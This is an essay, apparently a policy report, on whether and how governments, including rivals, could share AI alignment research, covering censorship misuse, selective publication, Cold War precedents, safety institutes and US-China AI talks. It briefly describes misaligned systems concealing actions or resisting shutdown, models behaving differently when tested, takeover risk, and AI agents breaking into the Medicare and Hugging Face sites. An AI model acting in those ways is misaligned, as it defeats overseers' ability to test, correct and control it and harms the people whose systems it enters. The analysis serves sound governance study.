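An alignment method that does not make models more capable could still be dangerous, because the developers and users whom an aligned model obeys may want to censor or oppress people.

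Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. The training used to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can also be used to stop one from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann report that China's internet regulator asks developers to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

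Repressive states are not the only ones to use alignment methods in this way. Ball and Hackemann also mention Elon Musk's changes to the political views of his company's chatbot, Grok, and the Trump administration's pressure on American developers. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop.

Newer alignment methods could make a censor's work easier. For example, a government could follow the steps Anthropic published but rewrite the training answers to fit its own doctrine instead of Claude's constitution. But further sharing probably adds little to the censorship of today's chatbots, because Chinese developers already know how to train a model to refuse.

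The danger grows as AI systems become more capable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that someone could use a very powerful AI system to seize control of a country only if it reliably followed their instructions throughout a long plan. On this view, misalignment incidentally makes it harder for a dictator to take power using AI.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that aligning AI with everybody's interests would avoid the problem in principle, because the AI would refuse to serve a dictator. But whoever has the weights can retrain the model, and a small amount of fine-tuning is often enough to undo its earlier training.

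The reply is that a powerful AI system nobody can control would threaten the dictator's opponents as well as the dictator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a misaligned system might conceal its actions or resist shutdown, and says it is unclear whether existing research directions will be enough as systems become more capable. If a repressive state is going to build a powerful system anyway, people in other countries are better off if that state knows how to control it.

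To see when this reply succeeds, suppose that sharing a method would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but raise the chance that a government used its AI to entrench a dictatorship from 30 per cent to 40 per cent. Sharing would then reduce expected harm only if a takeover were more than ten times as bad as the dictatorship. Many people would agree that it was if it meant human extinction. If the method were used on a chatbot that had no chance of taking over, sharing it would increase the risk of repression without reducing the risk of a takeover.

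The reply also assumes that the state would build the system with or without help. If its leaders were holding back because they did not trust their own AI, a better alignment method could remove their reason for caution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats an AI system as safe to deploy only while its capability is below the level its developer can handle safely. If a developer can handle level 50 and has reached level 55, a shared method that raises the safe limit to 60 makes its system safe. If the developer responds by advancing to level 65, its system is unsafe again and more powerful than before.

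The objection is therefore strongest for present systems and for states that would otherwise wait, while the reply is strongest when a state will not stop and is close to building something it could not control. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a particular government would wait or press ahead.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest robustness research as a partial solution. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, without choosing what that behaviour should be. A robust model would be harder for terrorists to misuse. But citizens sometimes use the same tricks to get past censorship, so robustness would also make censorship harder to evade.

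### Ways to share selectively

Researchers can publish selectively, starting with results that help others recognise a problem without helping them build a stronger model. These include protocols, most verification tools, and negative results, such as evidence that a popular training method hides misbehaviour instead of removing it.

They can also separate a general tool from its sensitive contents. Anyone can use AISI's testing software, Inspect, without seeing a government's tests for cyberattacks. When two countries want to run a sensitive test together, a secure computing environment can hide the questions from the people who supply the model. Countries could also agree on standards for protecting model weights without revealing how they protect their own.

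For training and oversight methods, researchers could measure how much their work improves capabilities before they publish it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* proposes funding only projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a threshold. This would be hard to apply because a correlation across many models describes a benchmark, not the effect of one project. Testing the same model before and after applying a method would be more informative, though it would still miss a commercial effect like that of RLHF.

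If a method had a large spillover into dangerous capabilities, researchers could share it first with a few developers and safety institutes and publish it later if nothing went wrong, because nobody can recall a published paper. But during the delay, fewer people can check the method, and countries outside the group have to wait for something that might make their own systems safer. A delay is therefore easiest to justify for methods that only developers of frontier models could use.

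Someone also has to decide which results are too dangerous to share. A company has a commercial reason to exaggerate the spillover from a method that gives it an advantage, while a researcher who wants to publish has a reason to play it down. A reviewer with no stake in the method could judge better than either, provided the company gave them access to the method and test results.

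## Whether governments, including rivals, will work together on it

Two rival governments would have to agree on whom to trust with sensitive alignment methods before they could share them, and rivals seldom trust the same people. But rivals have worked together on dangerous technology, even during the Cold War, when both sides expected it to make them safer.

### What rivals have shared before

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues think this was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

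The United States needed nothing in return, because it became safer when Soviet weapons became harder to set off by mistake. A country could give away some alignment methods for the same reason. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing techniques that reliably make an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval, provided the techniques reveal nothing sensitive.

But the Americans had a working lock to describe, and it did not make anyone's bomb more powerful. Alignment researchers have no method they can rely on for much more capable models, and some of their methods, such as RLHF, also make models more useful. A developer in a rival country might also need a lot of help to get a method working on its own models, and giving that help would reveal more than sharing a simple design.

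The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is closer to the joint testing that the Venice scientists wanted. American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The experiment helped the two sides agree on how to check compliance, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

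The scientists only had to measure the size of an explosion, and each side could bring its own instruments. Alignment has no unit of measurement comparable to the kiloton. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and its developer can retrain it the day after the inspectors leave. The experiment is therefore a better guide to checking how much computing power a country has used than to checking whether its models are aligned.

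Bucknall and colleagues also mention the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or supply its own aircraft. Governments could adapt this rule for AI by letting the inspected country's experts examine the testing software before anyone runs it. As relations worsened, however, the United States left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of breaking the rules, and Russia left the following year.

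Countries joined ITER, the fusion experiment in France, mainly to share a cost none wanted to bear alone. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, so rivals can evidently build something together. But Bucknall and colleagues note that the project is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on course to overtake it. The project is difficult partly because members supply many of the parts themselves. This benefits their own industries, but parts made in different countries have to fit together.

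A nine-year delay is longer than the history of OpenAI's GPT models, the first of which appeared in 2018. A joint alignment laboratory that ran that late would open with a plan for studying obsolete models. Fortunately, most alignment research does not need one enormous machine. A reactor cannot run until every essential part is in place, but the Alignment Project could give grants to 60 teams without one team's delay holding up the others.

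### Institutes that test models together

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, China, the United States and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI. The Atlantic Council's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* reports that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for collaboration on unintended harms from frontier models. Wu also attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. The declaration did not fund any research.

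Joint technical work began among a smaller group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members did not include China. Even so, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the network and its joint testing among America's contributions to AI governance. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led that report for the conference, an international body based in Beijing.

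In the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. This modest finding is useful because governments that disagree about a model would first have to rule out differences in how they set up their tests. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

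In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) note that AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both later dropped the word "safety" from their names. They interpret the changes as part of a wider turn towards innovation and competition. In December 2025 the network also dropped the word, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

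The new name is clumsy but describes the joint work fairly well, since the institutes have worked together on measuring what models do. They have not run a joint programme to find better ways of aligning models. The Alignment Project does fund such research, but it is a British fund with foreign partners.

### Britain and the middle powers

Britain's agreements with individual countries go further than the network does. Under its May 2026 agreement with Australia, the two countries' institutes are to do joint research and exchange staff. Britain and Canada announced a partnership between their institutes at the G7 summit in June 2025, according to Shamir and Khullar.

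Britain, Canada and Australia are also the three countries whose public bodies have put money into the Alignment Project. Australia's institute joined the fund by February 2026, before it signed the agreement in May, so agreements between institutes may not be what leads governments to share the cost of alignment research. Governments that already want to work together may both sign agreements and share costs.

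A larger group is forming among the middle powers, countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China. In October 2026, 20 of them and the European Union issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland led the effort, and that the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain did not sign. Chatham House considers the statement promising but only a call to action, and wants Britain to take a leading role.

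Middle powers can pay for alignment research, as Canada and Germany are doing through LawZero, but they cannot supply access to most of the leading proprietary models. Even AISI temporarily lost its early access in September, at the White House's request. A coalition without the United States could support theoretical research and work on open-weight models, but American companies, and probably American officials, would have to agree before its researchers could try their methods on the newest systems.

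### How experts from rival countries agreed on an agenda

Experts from China and the United States have agreed on what to study more easily than their governments have. Singapore brought many of them together in May 2026 for its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. They updated the research agenda from the first meeting, in April 2025, and published the result in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

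More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as well as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed too, along with people from the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research academy. Nobody from the American government's institute is on the list of contributors.

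The contributors argue that rivals often share an interest in agreeing on the direction of safety research and in sharing much of what they learn, except sensitive intellectual property, because this helps everyone with little or no loss of competitive advantage. They also urge the leaders of the main AI powers and companies to agree to share information and collaborate on research "for the global public good", wording close to Hogarth's.

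Such an agenda can prevent duplication and help funders see which gaps to fill, but it commits nobody to pay for anything. The exception is also broad and covers developers' reward methods, so the companies could endorse the whole agenda and still withhold the material that alignment researchers most want.

The contributors also had less at stake than diplomats do. A Huawei engineer and an OpenAI researcher can agree that tests should still work when a model detects that it is being tested, but it is less clear whether their employers or governments would let them build such a test together.

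### Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers

International collaboration is fairly normal in universities. Bucknall and colleagues cite evidence that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote papers with Americans, and it was still ahead at the end of the study period.

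Most AI safety papers by American researchers had no foreign co-authors, however, so China has the largest share of a fairly small category. A paper also counts toward every foreign country represented among its authors, so an American paper with co-authors in Beijing and London appears in both the Chinese and British figures.

A more serious limit is that Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the figures for those years were incomplete. The series therefore ends just as the United States began its broad restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, in October 2022. It is good evidence that rivalry did not prevent joint work before then, but it does not show whether joint work has survived the restrictions, or how much of it concerned the most capable models.

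American academics who want to work with colleagues in China typically have to check them and their institutions against sanctions lists. They may also have to consider whether anyone could misuse the research, whether the partner has military links, and whether export controls cover any equipment or software. Suppose a university team wanted to test a lie detector for language models with a laboratory in Beijing. The project would probably pass these checks if it used a published method and an open-weight model. But the team would need to do the paperwork before knowing whether the idea was any good, so a small group might reasonably look for a partner in Toronto instead.

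### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. Officials from the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that neither country should build AI into its nuclear command and control systems.

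The next dialogue with a public result came almost two years later, under President Trump. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it.

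One advantage of talks led by trade officials is that senior people already meet regularly, but a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt the talks. They are also an odd place to deal with technical research, since few people at a treasury or commerce ministry could judge an alignment method.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to continue the dialogue, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House expected it to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

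OpenAI's breach of the Medicare website illustrates the case for the channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that a hotline's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

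Cooperation also depends on how quickly governments learn of incidents. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes incident reporting as one area where US and Chinese rules have converged. New York gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, California requires reports of events such as loss of control or theft of weights, and Chinese rules call for rapid reporting. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already discovered. If officials in both capitals received reports within three days, they could use the channel to warn each other while the warning was still useful.

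Alignment researchers could learn from such reports, but only if officials shared more than a warning. A message such as "One of our agents has entered your network, and this is not an attack" might prevent a military crisis, but to help prevent the next breach, researchers would want the transcript and some account of how the developer trained the agent, which is what companies are least willing to release.

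Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that America's dialogue with China was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the official talks have come to sharing alignment research. Knowing how to test models well is valuable, and each country could explain its methods without revealing a model.

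When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, and the public knows of it because Bessent described it on television. Even a firm agreement of this kind would limit what armies delegate to AI without making the AI any more reliable.

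Xi's stated reason for cooperation was similar to Bessent's. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Taiwanese report said the two countries would hold another AI dialogue on 27 November.

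However, VOA reports that Trump publicly opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that needed careful oversight. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more room to approve talks with China, but Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

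If Chan is right about Trump's motives, a shrinking lead would make the White House less willing to talk. The opposite is also plausible, since a country that is no longer sure of winning has more to gain from rules that bind its rival. One autumn of summits is too little evidence to show which is correct.

### Chips and competition

On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the American commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He saw no conflict between this position and the agreement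 on military decisions.

The Chinese-led report for the World Internet Conference takes the opposite view, arguing that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and that a "zero-sum game mindset" makes countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. Since the report appeared in November 2025, the two governments have tightened the controls and started the dialogue at almost the same time, so controls evidently do not rule out official talks.

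Restrictions on access to chips could get in the way of joint research. Many alignment experiments need chips, and a Chinese partner who cannot rent the best ones abroad can contribute less. The American partners could run the experiments themselves, but the Chinese team would have to take the results on trust, which defeats much of the purpose of working together. Theory and small experiments on open-weight models would be affected least.

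### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Shanghai is also WAICO's likely headquarters.

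Xi told an audience there that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the new organisation. He also called for AI to remain under human control. He warned against countries that stretch the idea of national security to put their own interests first, which Chatham House took as a reference to the United States.

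Chinese leaders also use the language of public goods. Xi said in 2025 that the organisation could help make AI a public good for the international community. He applied the phrase to AI itself, as the United Nations advisory body did and Hogarth did not. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta that joined on those terms would expect models, computing power and training, but would have little reason to expect a research programme on alignment. Chinese officials describe the organisation mainly as a place to deepen cooperation on innovation.

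Chatham House thinks China wants the organisation to counterbalance American influence over global norms. In its view, Beijing and Washington both focus too much on who may have AI models and too little on what the models do. The American equivalent, Pax Silica, fits that description. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a US-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. Its fund is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to track and speed up shipments.

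China's most useful contribution to alignment research may be the capable open-weight models its companies release. Researchers anywhere can study them without organised collaboration or permission from Beijing or Washington. Chatham House judged that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, could compete with the latest American models.

At a United Nations summit in Geneva that month, a Chinese government academy also invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and methods for evaluating models. Such an exchange would overlap with what the network of safety institutes already does. If the two groups ran the same tests on the same open-weight model, they could check whether their results agreed before either had to share anything secret.

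### What the United Nations can offer

All 193 members of the United Nations had seats at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres appealed there for a global system to govern AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This is an obstacle to a worldwide alignment programme, because the governments that would have to approve it mostly have a different priority. They would be more likely to support a fund that paid for alignment research and also trained researchers in poorer countries than one that paid for research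 alone.

The United Nations also has a scientific panel of 40 members, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel warned in its first report that policymakers may not have clear evidence about AI until it is too late to act on it. The panel summarises research but does not fund it, and its chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence. Its mandate lasts three years. The dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

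Some analysts doubt that governments will do much until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to real international change if decision-makers have prepared for it. The paper recommends agreeing in advance on which risks are unacceptable and having draft treaties ready for governments to adopt quickly.

The events of 2026 fit this argument to some extent, since Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But this kind of preparation works better for rules than for research. Governments can draft a treaty in advance and adopt it when a crisis comes, but an alignment method has to be discovered first, and a crisis would leave researchers little time to look for one.

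### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, for 2027. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November 2027 summit. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that the world could not wait that long to act. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter from AISI, which said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

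10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. This last guardrail includes keeping AI away from people who would misuse it.

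The first guardrail is almost a definition of successful alignment, so G20 leaders could meet it only if researchers made progress first, whereas they could keep a promise of openness and outside checks next year. The compact therefore gives governments a good reason to fund alignment research.

Burnham has not yet asked other governments to work together on alignment research. He offered them AISI's expertise and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. His government's latest budget added £500 million for work that includes testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but Downing Street did not say how much, if any, would go to alignment. A contribution of £10 million from each of the G20's 19 countries would total £190 million, about seven times what the Alignment Project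 has raised.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, and says Britain needs the United States and China on board. That will be difficult, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Few people know what form the compact will take, and Britain will probably avoid any major step in Miami and begin with private talks. One senior figure familiar with the discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing", though the article notes that the Ukraine coalition of that name has moved slowly for almost two years.

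Trump's opposition to global regulation would be a serious obstacle to a compact made up of rules, but less of one to joint research, because funding alignment studies or publishing better tests regulates nobody. Bessent already expects to exchange testing practices with China, and Xi has said that he wants AI to stay under human control. Britain could therefore ask both governments to support a shared research fund even if they reject the rest of the compact. Leaders might then present the fund as their answer to the problem and leave the harder commitments for another summit.
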